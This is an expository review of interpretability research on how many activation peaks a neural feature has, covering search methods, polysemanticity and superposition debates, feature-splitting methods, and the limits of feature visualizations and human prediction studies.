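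The peaks a search finds depend on the image generator it uses. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) searched for preferred images with both the original generator, which tends to produce textures, and BigGAN, which produces whole objects from codes of 256 numbers. For network units, the texture generator reached higher activations in every layer they tested, even the output layer. Many of the best BigGAN images are therefore peaks only among the images BigGAN can produce.

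They also ran both searches on the same sites in monkeys. Both searches succeeded in 61 sessions in the inferotemporal cortex, and they ended at almost identical average responses, about 0.82 on a scale where 1 is the highest average in the session. The two images usually looked different as a whole but tended to share local details, such as a curved edge. We cannot tell without a path between the images whether they lie on separate peaks or in one broad region of strong responses that each generator crosses in a different place.

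### How much change a unit tolerates

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) measured how different an image can become while a unit keeps responding. The search looks for images that keep the unit's activation close to its value for a preferred image but differ from that image as much as possible, either in pixels or in the activations of an earlier layer. It keeps an image unless another does better on both goals. Like the searches in monkeys, it uses an evolutionary algorithm and a generator that takes codes of 4,096 numbers.

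The searches covered 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, with ten searches per unit. When they maximized pixel distance, the images ended up on average 271 away from the preferred image, with activation only 34 per cent lower. That is 70 per cent of the greatest possible distance, 388, which would require changing every colour value from 0 to 1. Most of the change was in brightness and contrast. When the searches maximized distance in a middle layer, texture and colour changed most. In a late layer, the viewpoint or the number of objects changed most.

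They also looked for small changes that silence a unit. At an average pixel distance of only 72, the activation had fallen by 111 per cent, to slightly below zero. The images that a unit tolerates can therefore be nearly four times as far away as the images that silence it. This fits poorly with the nearly round peaks that Wang and Ponce found in the layer before the output, but a peak's roundness depends on how one measures distance, and the two measures differ. Pixel distance treats a change in brightness as large, while the measure that Wang and Ponce used follows visible similarity more closely.

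The searches for tolerated images also started from random codes, so some of the images may belong to other peaks. A range of 271 could be the width of one large region or the spread of several small ones. For one unit, Tausani and colleagues estimated in two ways how many dimensions the tolerated images occupy. The estimate based on nearest neighbours was about a tenth of the one based on the directions of greatest overall variation. They take this to mean the set is strongly curved, but several separate clusters with different orientations could produce a similar gap.

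People did not always recognize the tolerated images. In a test with 25 participants and 12 categories, images for the adversarially trained network were easiest to recognize when the search had maximized pixel distance, and harder when it had used deeper layers. For an ordinary network, images from searches that used a late layer were easiest to recognize. All these images strongly activate the unit, so a clear image at the peak does not guarantee that the others are clear.

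### From search results to a count

Before counting search results as peaks, researchers have to check that the searches reached one. In 2026, Wang and Ponce checked this for neurons by changing the code of the final BigGAN image along 10 to 20 perpendicular directions. At a peak, the response should fall on both sides along each direction. If it keeps rising in one direction, the search stopped before reaching a peak.

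After searches that strongly raised the firing rate, 342 of 660 directions had a clear effect on the response. Of these, 52 per cent gave a bell-shaped curve and 12 per cent a ramp. After weaker searches, only 103 directions had a clear effect, of which 25 per cent gave a bell-shaped curve and 36 per cent a ramp. Counting every end point as a peak would therefore include many points on slopes. The convergence checks described earlier avoid this for network units.

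No one seems to have published a count of peaks per unit, but existing data might provide a first one. The 792,000 searches by Wang and Ponce include 40 random starts for each unit at each activation level, with no reward or penalty for distance. One could continue the searches at the highest level uphill until they converge, merge the near-duplicates and apply the Good–Turing and Chao1 estimates. Forty starts have a 95 per cent chance of finding a given basin that captures at least 7 per cent of random starts. The ten starts per unit used by Tausani and colleagues would give the same chance only for basins that capture at least 26 per cent.

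### Features of a language model

For features found by sparse autoencoders, the evidence is even less direct. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) searched for prompts that activate such features in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. A search changes a prompt by replacing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A prompt is a local peak if no single replacement raises the activation.

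Cardoso and colleagues tested an existing search method on 50 features, most of them hard to activate. At each step, the method uses the gradient to list promising replacements, tries a random selection of them and keeps the best. They ran it three times from each of two starting prompts. Among runs from the same prompt, the highest and lowest final activations differed by a median of 20% of the feature's highest activation in a large text dataset. They take this as a sign that the searches get stuck at different local peaks.

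The gap shows that one search is not enough, but the end points may not be peaks. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so a prompt of ten tokens has about 2.6 million neighbours that differ in one token. The method tried 32 of them per step, so some runs may have stopped at prompts that a single replacement could still have improved. Comparing only activations could also miss peaks, because two runs with equal activations may have ended at unrelated prompts.

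Cardoso and colleagues propose a new method that could help count peaks. It keeps three groups of prompts apart during the search, so that variants of one good prompt do not crowd out the rest. It reached a higher activation than the existing method on 70 per cent of 486 features from six layers. They did not report how many different kinds of prompt activate each feature. Running the method with many more groups and testing every single-token replacement in the final prompts would give a count of local peaks, but it would take a lot of computation.

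### What theory predicts for random networks

For networks with random weights, mathematicians can calculate an expected number of peaks. Di Lillo (2025), in *Critical Points of Random Neural Networks*, studied networks with extremely wide layers, whose inputs lie on a d-dimensional sphere. The result depends on a number κ′(1), which describes what a layer does to two very similar inputs. If it is below 1, the layer makes them more alike, and if it is above 1, the layer makes them less alike. For smooth activation functions, the expected number of peaks changes with the number of layers L as follows:

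- If κ′(1) is below 1, the number levels off.
- If κ′(1) equals 1, the number grows in proportion to L^(d/2).
- If κ′(1) is above 1, the number grows in proportion to κ′(1)^(Ld/2).

With κ′(1) = 1.2, each additional layer multiplies the number of peaks by about 2.5 when d = 10 and by about 9,000 when d = 100. The same formulas apply to passes, with different constants.

The theorem does not cover ReLU networks because their outputs are not smooth enough. Di Lillo counted the peaks and passes of such networks numerically and found that the number kept rising as the grid became finer, which suggests there may be infinitely many in the limit of infinite width. A ReLU network of finite width has finitely many linear pieces and therefore finitely many isolated peaks, but it can have so many tiny ones that the count depends mainly on the grid's resolution. This is another reason to state a minimum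 barrier.

The expected number of peaks does not keep falling as layers are added in any of these cases, whereas the maps of trained networks show simpler landscapes in later layers. Training may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that the maps cover only a small area around one preferred image, while the theory counts peaks over the whole sphere. Repeating the contour maps on a network with random weights would help separate the two explanations.

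## Whether separate peaks carry separate meanings

Even an exact count of a feature's peaks would not give the number of concepts the feature responds to. The number of funnels is a geometric property, which a program can compute once a researcher has chosen the search space and a minimum barrier. The number of concepts depends on what people regard as one thing. The two numbers can differ in either direction:

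| | One concept | Two unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| One funnel | A unit responds to fur of any length, and short fur changes gradually into long fur | A unit adds a response to cats and a response to cars, so the best image contains both |
| Two funnels | A unit responds to cars seen from the front or the side, but hardly at all to a car at an angle | A unit takes the stronger of a response to cats and a response to cars |

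Hill and colleagues' map of handwritten digits has one concept in two funnels, because the two tilts of the digit 1 each joined another digit before they joined each other.

In the right-hand column, the unit responds to the same two things in both rows but combines them differently. Let w₁ and w₂ be perpendicular templates of length 1 for a cat and a car. If the unit takes the better match, there are two peaks of height 0.5 with a barrier of 0.25 between them, as calculated earlier. If it adds the two matches, the only peak is w₁ + w₂, with a height of 1. Fading the cat into the car then keeps the activation at exactly 1, because one match rises as fast as the other falls. But if the search uses a generator that always draws a single, solid object, it can't produce the fade or the combined image, so the unit that adds the matches also appears to have two peaks.

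### Polysemanticity and superposition

The best-known polysemantic feature is a neuron (or unit) in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues showed in *Zoom In* (2020) that it responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual argument that these have nothing in common. If the neuron detected a shared property such as sleekness, it should also respond to snakes and ferrets. According to that account, researchers ran tests of this kind and found that the neuron responded only to cats and cars.

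The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of neuron activations. A layer of n neurons has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent cats, cars and trees, which appear in an image with strengths s₁, s₂ and s₃. The network can use three directions 120° apart, which gives the neurons these activations:

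n₁ = s₁ − ½s₂ − ½s₃

n₂ = 0.87(s₂ − s₃)

A later layer can estimate the strength of cats from n₁. If there is only a cat, n₁ is 1, which is correct. If there is only a car, n₁ is −½, which a ReLU turns into zero. The estimate is wrong when a cat and a car appear together, because n₁ is then ½ instead of 1. If each thing independently appears in 1 per cent of images, only about 2 per cent of images with a cat also contain a car or a tree, so the network loses little accuracy. But the neurons are hard to interpret, because the first rises for cats and falls for both cars and trees, and the second rises for cars and falls for trees.

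A neuron may look polysemantic for reasons other than superposition. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests that a network may use concepts people do not recognize. For example, someone who has not studied thermodynamics might see a direction respond both to warmth and to the mixing of two gases and call it polysemantic, when it tracks a single concept, entropy.

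### A second look at the classic cases

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread these cases, including in *Zoom In*. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, describes the new reading, in which the cat-and-car neuron responds to V shapes, including flames, the pointed faces of foxes, the fronts of cars and the jets of water from a fireboat. Round things, such as balls and wheels, lower its activation. Cammarata's team reached this conclusion by keeping the search close to how real images activate the neuron and by also looking for the inputs that suppress it most.

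Finding what suppresses a neuron means mapping −f as well as f, and this works only if f is the activation before the ReLU. The new reading also contradicts the older report that only cats and cars activate the neuron, so one could test it by starting searches from flames and fireboats and checking whether they end at strong peaks that still look like flames and fireboats.

The other classic case was a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah had interpreted this as the network storing the car feature in a combination of neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now writes that no later neurons read that combination. According to 高, the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera. Their optimized images all showed dogs because the training data contained far more dogs than cars,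 and the search got stuck in a basin of dog images.

If that is right, these neurons resemble the 38-atom cluster, where most searches end in the wider of two funnels. They also resemble the hidden units for which Nguyen and colleagues started from images of a photocopier and a truck and got a yellow dog both times. Counting where searches from car photographs, dog photographs and random noise end would show whether most of them reach a dog basin.

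Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what the essay calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to detect patterns related to the one it already detects, then patterns related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Retrained networks also provide evidence. Early studies found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret when the architecture is improved but the network's size and training data stay the same. Networks across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had neurons for coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, whereas superposition would predict neurons that respond to arbitrary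 mixtures of concepts.

In a harsher test that 高 describes, Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten were readable, and one for curves and rings had replaced ten separate curve detectors. This is evidence against packing in that layer. But it is an early layer, where curves and circles have much in common. The same cut would be a harder test in a late layer, which has to distinguish hundreds of kinds of object.

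### How many jobs a neuron has

For language models, Cammarata counts jobs separately for a neuron's positive and negative activations, which are called its poles. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, suggest that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI, about 1.7 per cent of neurons were found interpretable three years earlier, by the project's most generous measure.

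The estimate depends on how many weak activations are included. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says that weak activations like these mostly add related things. Counting only strong activations puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97 per cent, though the samples were small. The estimate also depends on whether the same idiom in two languages counts as one thing or two.

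A disconnectivity graph has a similar dependence on the cutoff. Suppose a neuron has peaks at 10, 6 and 3. The pass between the first two is at 5, and the pass from the third to the others is at 1. The number of separate regions above a cutoff is then:

| Lowest activation included | Separate regions |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1 |
| 5.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 |

Lowering the cutoff can therefore reduce or increase the count. Reporting the whole tree avoids choosing one cutoff, but someone still has to decide whether the branches are related.

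That decision is hard to make objectively. 高 describes a neuron that began with rapeseed flowers and spread to yellow things, round things, dogs in fields of flowers and finally broccoli. With this many steps, a person could connect almost any two things. *NeuronScope* (2026) reports a similar problem with automated descriptions, which become vague when one description has to cover all of a neuron's activations. A useful control would give raters artificial neurons made from randomly chosen pairs of jobs. If the raters called half of these pairs related, the 90 per cent estimate would mean much less.

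### Replies and follow-up studies

The essay drew mixed reactions, several of which appear in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

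In a November companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later neurons use its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though they describe some neurons as "genuinely polysemantic". Using their descriptions of neurons, a program could write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Such text could give a search starting points that no dataset contains.

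testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replied that results of this kind depend on the texts in the sample. The post asks for tests on nonsense, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. A neuron with one job in ordinary text could have another in these.

In another reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model has to keep active on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, although the share of neurons fell. This makes a large model's behaviour harder to explain fully, but it does not bear directly on how many jobs each neuron has. The group plans a separate study of the 90 per cent estimate.

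The disagreement is partly about which component of a model to examine. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) start from the standard view that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on context. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to, but not in the neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

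Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when a prompt is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The two prompts have little in common, so a map of the neuron's inputs might well put them in separate funnels, even though the neuron does the same thing in both cases.

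### What a ridge or an isolated funnel would mean

A landscape map could test whether a neuron's responses are connected. If its additional meanings developed from its main one through related steps, inputs between the main meaning and each additional one should also activate it. If the network packed unrelated meanings into the neuron, the map should show isolated funnels.

In the template model, suppose a neuron responds to the best match among four templates of length 1, spaced 30° apart so that the first and last are at right angles. The response along the path through all four never drops more than 0.0335 below the peaks, which is 7 per cent of their height. Without the two middle templates, the drop is 0.25, or 50 per cent. An elastic band calculation between the first and last templates would easily distinguish these cases.

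Weak offshoots need a different test because they may have no peak of their own. Suppose the main template has length 1 and an offshoot lies 30° away. The offshoot forms a separate peak only if its length is more than cos 30°, or 0.87. With a length of 0.8, it is a shoulder on the main peak, and a search that starts there ends at the main template. An unrelated template, also of length 0.8 but at right angles to the main one, keeps its own peak, so a search for peaks would find it and miss the offshoot. To find the shoulder, one can search for inputs that hold the activation at a lower level, as Wang and Ponce did.

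However, a ridge would not prove that the neuron grew by related steps. A neuron that simply adds unrelated responses to cats and cars also has a ridge between them, as calculated above. In pixel space, the thin paths found in classifiers could connect the two anyway. The images along the ridge are more informative than its height. If the neuron detects V shapes, the images in the middle could show a fox or a flame. If it adds two unrelated responses, they are more likely to show a faded cat over a faded car, or the two side by side.

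Related meanings can also produce isolated funnels, so finding such funnels would not prove arbitrary packing either. To get from "diy" to "do it yourself" by changing one token at a time, a search has to pass through fragments that may hardly activate the neuron, even though its response to the second phrase grew out of its response to the first. Similarly, thin lines that meet at 30° share few pixels with lines that meet at 90°, so if an image neuron for V shapes relied on separate detectors for the two angles, it would have separate peaks for what a person calls one shape.

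Mapping the same neuron at several points during training would help, since the dispute is about how neurons come to respond to several things. Under recursive generalization, a new response should first appear as a shoulder on an existing peak and perhaps separate later. Under packing, it could appear far from any existing peak. The method also needs to be tested on cases with a known answer. One could add the activations of a cat unit and a car unit from the same layer, map the sum, and see whether the result differs from the maps of real neurons that respond to two things.

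### Splitting a feature without a landscape

Other methods divide a feature's responses into kinds without measuring any barriers. SIEVE, which Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) present in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, works on the second-to-last layer of image classifiers:

1. Keep a neuron only if its 99th-percentile activation is high compared with its median.
2. Take the 20 images that activate it most, and crop each to the region that the neuron responds to.
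3. Cluster the crops by their visual features.
4. Find the two descriptions that best fit each cluster, from a fixed list.
5. Generate new images from each description, and measure how reliably they activate the neuron.

The last step can rule out a plausible description. For one neuron in ResNet-18, the top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 26 per cent for images of small round beards and 98 per cent for images of curly dense coats. Across neurons in ResNet-50, SIEVE's descriptions had an average activation rate of 86 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for the best earlier method. The same step could test the description "V shape" for the cat-and-car neuron, using new images of things that are neither cats nor cars.

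SIEVE can miss a rare or weak facet. If 5 per cent of the strongest images belong to a second facet, a random sample of 20 will miss it 36 per cent of the time. Clustering can also find too many facets. Ji and colleagues choose the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which compares distances within clusters with distances between them. The score is undefined for a single cluster, so a program that relies on it alone always finds at least two.

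In 2024, Dreyer and colleagues introduced PURE, which clusters a neuron's top images by the neurons in earlier layers that drive the response. PURE can separate two images that look alike but activate the neuron through different earlier neurons. It can also split one concept in two, for example if a car neuron responds to wheels in side views and to headlights in front views. Tigges and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models with their modes.

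A sparse autoencoder splits the activity of a whole layer into features, each with its own direction. A feature whose direction has a large entry for a neuron accounts for part of what that neuron does. The method can reveal a concept spread over many neurons, which a map of a single neuron would not show. Turner and colleagues treat such methods as the remedy for polysemantic neurons. According to 高, however, Cammarata found that autoencoder features respond to a range of inputs several times as broad as the range for individual neurons, and suspects that the method creates some of the features it appears to find. One way to compare features and neurons would be to map the landscapes of both with the same generator.

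| Method | Splits a feature by | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basins | Drops in activation between inputs | Strong inputs that no dataset contains | Concepts joined by a ridge, and offshoots without a peak |
| SIEVE | Appearance of the top image regions | Visibly different kinds of image | Facets outside the top 20 images |
| PURE | Earlier neurons that drive the response | Different routes to the same activation | Facets outside the chosen images |
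| Sparse autoencoder | Patterns across the whole layer | Concepts spread over several neurons | Concepts that are rare in its training data |

One could easily combine basins with circuits by recording, for each preferred input, how much each neuron in the previous layer contributes to the activation. Suppose three earlier neurons contribute 6, 3 and 1 at one peak, and 0, 1 and 8 at another. The cosine similarity of the two lists is 0.20, where 1 would mean the same proportions, so the peaks have largely different causes. If two isolated peaks had a similarity near 1, they would more likely be two versions of one pattern. One should also check what the neuron's output does at each peak, because the neuron that adds "John" could be activated by different earlier neurons on its two prompts and still have the same effect.

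## When a single image misrepresents a feature

A feature visualization can show a true maximum of the response landscape and still give the wrong idea of what drives the feature. Another funnel may have a peak almost as high. The peak shown may be narrow, lie on a ridge of images that activate the feature equally strongly, or be far from anything in a photograph. The image also leaves out everything that activates the feature weakly or suppresses it. A map of basins and barriers helps more with some of these problems than with others.

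### Two funnels of similar height

Suppose a feature's activation peaks at two different inputs, with values of 10 and 9.8. A researcher who runs several searches and keeps only the strongest result loses the second input, even if half of the searches find it.

Which image is highest can also depend on the penalty. Suppose the penalty is λ times an image's roughness, and the roughness is 2 for the first image and 1.5 for the second. If the images hardly change with λ, their heights are 10 − 2λ and 9.8 − 1.5λ. The first image is higher at λ = 0.3 and the second at λ = 0.5, so a small change in λ replaces the published image with an unrelated one.

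If searches had entered both funnels, a disconnectivity graph would show two stems of nearly equal length, but not whether the two images belong to one concept or two.

### A narrow highest peak

A higher peak does not necessarily have a larger basin, so few searches may reach the highest peak. In that case, the image that produces the strongest response is not typical of what drives the feature, and showing only the image that searches find most often leaves out the strongest response.

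Bladon and Bent avoid this choice by picking a representative image by eye. This gives clearer illustrations, but someone who expects a brain area to respond to faces will probably pick the image that looks most like a face.

A narrow peak appears on a basin map as a long branch with few hits, if any search has found it. The map does not show whether the peak matters for ordinary inputs. Determining that requires checking whether any photographs lie in its basin and how strongly they activate the feature.

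### A ridge of equivalent images

Many different images can activate a feature equally well with no barrier between them. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* gives examples from the monkey brain. For many neurons in V1, the most activating photographs contained edges at the same angle but in different positions. For several neurons in V4, the photographs shared a texture or shape but differed in colour. A reader who sees only one image cannot tell that the position or colour it shows is accidental.

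A ridge, such as the ring of images for the stripe feature, appears as a single leaf on a disconnectivity graph, but the search results can reveal it. If we ran 100 searches on the stripe feature, they could end at 100 different points on the ring, all with the same activation. Every result would have a hit count of one, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next search finds something new would be 100%. Elastic bands between the results would find no barriers. This distinguishes a ridge from many separate peaks, which would also produce a long list of new images but with barriers between them.

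### A peak far from any photograph

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a network processes optimized images in the same way as photographs. They used output units of Inception-V1, because everyone knows which class each of these units should detect. In each layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations caused by two images, for three kinds of pair:

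- two photographs of the same class, whose average similarity they set to 1
- two photographs of different classes, whose average similarity they set to 0
- a photograph and an optimized image for the same class.

If an optimized image for "airplane" contained what the network uses to recognize airplanes, the last kind of pair should score close to 1. The score was close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the network, where an optimized airplane resembled an airplane photograph about as little as a photograph of a flower or a pizza would. It rose only in the last third.

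One possible explanation is that any unusual image would score badly. To check this, Geirhos and colleagues compared photographs from two other collections, one of which contains only objects outside the network's training classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class from these collections were still much more similar to each other than optimized images were to photographs.

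The test covered ten classes, one network and one visualization method from 2017. Its scale can magnify small differences, because the researchers excluded a layer only if its two reference correlations differed by less than 0.01. For example, if a layer's reference correlations were 0.20 and 0.22, a drop of 0.02 would lower the score from 1 to 0. The method in *VITAL* would probably score higher, partly because it favors images that produce realistic activations inside the network.

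Optimized images also tend to activate units much more strongly than photographs do. The gap was smaller in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, where some photographs activated a unit slightly more than its optimized image did. Bladon and Bent warn that the predicted responses to their own images exceed the range for natural images, so conclusions about what a brain area encodes may reflect quirks of the model that predicts its responses.

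On a basin map, an unnatural peak looks like any other and may well be the highest. A search that starts from a photograph can still climb a long way from it, so starting from photographs does not solve the problem. Reporting the activation of the best photograph, and comparing layer by layer how the network processes that photograph and the optimized image, is more informative. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it. They add that someone who controls a network can deliberately make its visualizations misleading, so an outside auditor should not rely on them.

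### What a maximum says about other inputs

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a visualization can guarantee. In their theory, input values and activations both lie between 0 and 1. A user receives the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, along with those activations, and uses some rule to predict the activation f(x) for every other input x.

A simple rule is to always guess the midpoint between the lowest and highest activations, which is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem is that no rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error. For any function and any rule, there is another function with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range at some input.

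A function of one variable is enough to show the idea of the proof. Suppose the lowest activation is 0, at x = 0, and the highest is 1, at x = 1. One function stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises in a straight line to 1. Another rises to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5 the first is 0 and the second is 1, so any prediction of f(0.5) is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The user cannot tell whether f(0.5) is closer to the top or the bottom of the range.

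Knowing that f comes from a neural network does not help, because ReLU networks can compute both functions. Knowing that f never decreases does not help either. If f is convex, the theorem's lower bound on the error falls from a half to a quarter of the range.

The theorem assumes the user has the exact extremes, so better optimization would not avoid its conclusion. But it concerns the worst case, so one badly predicted input is enough to establish it, even if no photograph resembles that input. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces functions that mislead in this way. People can therefore predict the responses of real units better than chance without contradicting the theorem.

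A single image tells us more about a unit if we can make strong assumptions about the unit's function. If the unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels and the search uses the squared penalty described earlier, the preferred input is proportional to the weights, so it shows how the unit responds to every image, apart from a constant. Geirhos and colleagues looked for a similar effect in 84 units of Inception-V1. People tended to find a unit easier to interpret if the gradient changed direction less in the first steps of a search (a rank correlation of −0.36). The correlation was weaker over the whole search, and Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence very preliminary.

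### Whether a full map escapes the theorem

Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can have the same five or ten local maxima and behave very differently, even close to those maxima. Knowing the barriers between the maxima doesn't solve this problem. Between a peak at 10 and a pass at 5, one function might drop to just above 5 right beside the peak, while another might stay near 10 until just before the pass. Both have the same disconnectivity graph, but halfway along the path the first gives about 5 and the second about 10.

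A map supports some conclusions that a single maximum cannot. If the highest pass between two peaks is at 5, every path between them contains an input with an activation of 5 or less. If the list of peaks is complete, every input with an activation above 5 is connected to at least one listed peak by a path along which the activation stays above 5. Both conclusions depend on a complete search, which nobody can guarantee for a network of realistic size.

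To guarantee a prediction for a particular image, we also need a limit on how fast the activation can change. Suppose changing every input value by at most δ changes the activation by at most 2δ. If we measure the activation on a grid with ten evenly spaced values in every dimension, no input is more than 0.05 from a measured point in any dimension, so every prediction is correct to within 0.1. This takes 100 measurements in two dimensions, but 10⁴⁰⁹⁶ for a generator code of 4,096 numbers. In practice, to make useful predictions, we have to assume that real images occupy a small and fairly regular part of the space, and test that assumption with experiments.

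### Weak responses

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small share of its causal effect. The inputs that produced lower activations were often very different from the strongest examples, which did not reliably predict them. Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts.

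Weak responses can contribute more to a feature's average activation than strong ones if they are much more common. Suppose one image in 10,000 gives a feature an activation of 10, and 500 in 10,000 give it an activation of 2. The strong responses then contribute 0.001 to the average over all images, and the weak ones contribute 0.1, a hundred times as much.

A basin map misses weak responses that are only shoulders on a higher peak. One can look for these by searching at a lower activation or by sampling photographs from the middle of the activation range.

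### Inputs that suppress a feature

Many neurons in the brain fire at a steady baseline rate, so an image can lower their activity as well as raise it. In the dual-feature study, researchers recorded 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4 while monkeys looked at photographs. They trained networks to predict the responses, kept the 443 V1 and 205 V4 neurons whose responses the networks predicted well, and used the networks to estimate how each of these neurons would respond to 1.2 million images.

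They then focused on neurons whose responses vary above and below an elevated baseline, which they call non-sparse. The ten images that suppressed such a neuron most were about as similar to one another as the ten that activated it most. For non-sparse neurons in V4, an image's similarity to these two extremes explained 23 per cent of the variation in predicted response, compared with 4 per cent when random images replaced both extremes. Replacing either extreme alone also made the predictions worse. For the remaining, sparse neurons, similarity to the suppressing images barely improved the predictions.

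A picture of the preferred input therefore leaves out something systematic about many of these neurons, although most of the variation depends on neither extreme. Most of the results come from the predictive networks, but recordings did confirm that, for non-sparse neurons, the test photograph with the lowest predicted response usually lowered activity below baseline.

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, tested whether words can describe both extremes. They used a language model to summarize the 15 most and 15 least activating images for each neuron, and an image model to generate new pictures from each summary. In V4, pictures based on the most activating images drove 96.1 per cent of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to photographs, and pictures based on the least activating images drove 97.6 per cent below the 5th. Random photographs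 passed the upper threshold for about 10 per cent of neurons. In V1, only 56 per cent of neurons fell below the lower threshold, perhaps because fine patterns are hard to describe in words. The study used the same predictive networks to select the original images and evaluate the new ones, so the test cannot reveal errors in those networks.

In an artificial network, one can find the inputs that most suppress a unit by mapping −f before the ReLU. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, doubt that these inputs mean much. Because the ReLU discards negative values, the network gains nothing from making some images far more negative than others. In the first layer of Inception-V1, the most suppressing images looked roughly like the most activating ones with their colours reversed. In late layers, the two sets seemed unrelated. People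 could learn to predict one set from the other only in the first layer.

Hamblin and colleagues argue that inhibition matters most for images that would otherwise activate the feature by mistake. A banana feature, for example, should not respond to a duck's bill. To find such images, they estimate how much each activation hᵢ in an earlier layer contributes to the feature:

sᵢ = hᵢ · ∂f/∂hᵢ

E⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions, and E⁻ is the sum of the sizes of the negative ones. For most layers, the activation is close to E⁺ − E⁻. A plain patch of colour might have E⁺ = 0 and E⁻ = 0, while a "tense" image, which excites and inhibits the feature at once, might have E⁺ = 8 and E⁻ = 8.2. Both images leave the feature inactive. For a well-known curve detector in Inception-V1, some tense images contained a curve that the unit prefers and, elsewhere, a curve that inhibits it.

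A basin map of f or −f would miss a tense image, whose large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because its activation is near zero and it need not be a peak or a pit. A plain patch has almost the same activation. Separating the positive and negative contributions distinguishes the two images, but it can also give false alarms. When Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks with too few hidden neurons for their task, inputs unrelated to an output still made positive and negative contributions to it. Large opposing contributions can therefore come from interference between features packed into too few neurons, as well as from a mechanism that distinguishes bananas from bills.

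### How well people predict a unit's response

In the usual experiment, participants see one set of images that strongly activate a unit and another set that barely activate it. They then see two new photographs and choose the one they think activates the unit more. Random guesses are right half the time.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, 2020) reports that participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time when the examples were optimized images, and more often when they were photographs. With a single optimized image, accuracy was only 65 per cent, which reduced participants' advantage over guessing by more than half.

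*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, extended the experiment to 767 units in nine networks. With photographs as examples, accuracy was around 80 per cent for every network. Optimized images were less helpful in every network where they were tested. In a harder version of the task for ResNet-50, the new photographs came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top, and accuracy with optimized images as examples fell close to chance. Participants could learn very little from pictures of the peak about photographs that still activated the unit more strongly than 99 per cent of others did.

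Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder photographs might produce a different kind of response from the examples. They thought this unlikely because a histogram of the activations has a single hump. However, a feature with two equally high funnels could produce the same histogram, because a histogram shows how strong the responses are but not which images cause them. One could test this by checking whether searches from the harder photographs end in the same funnels as the examples.

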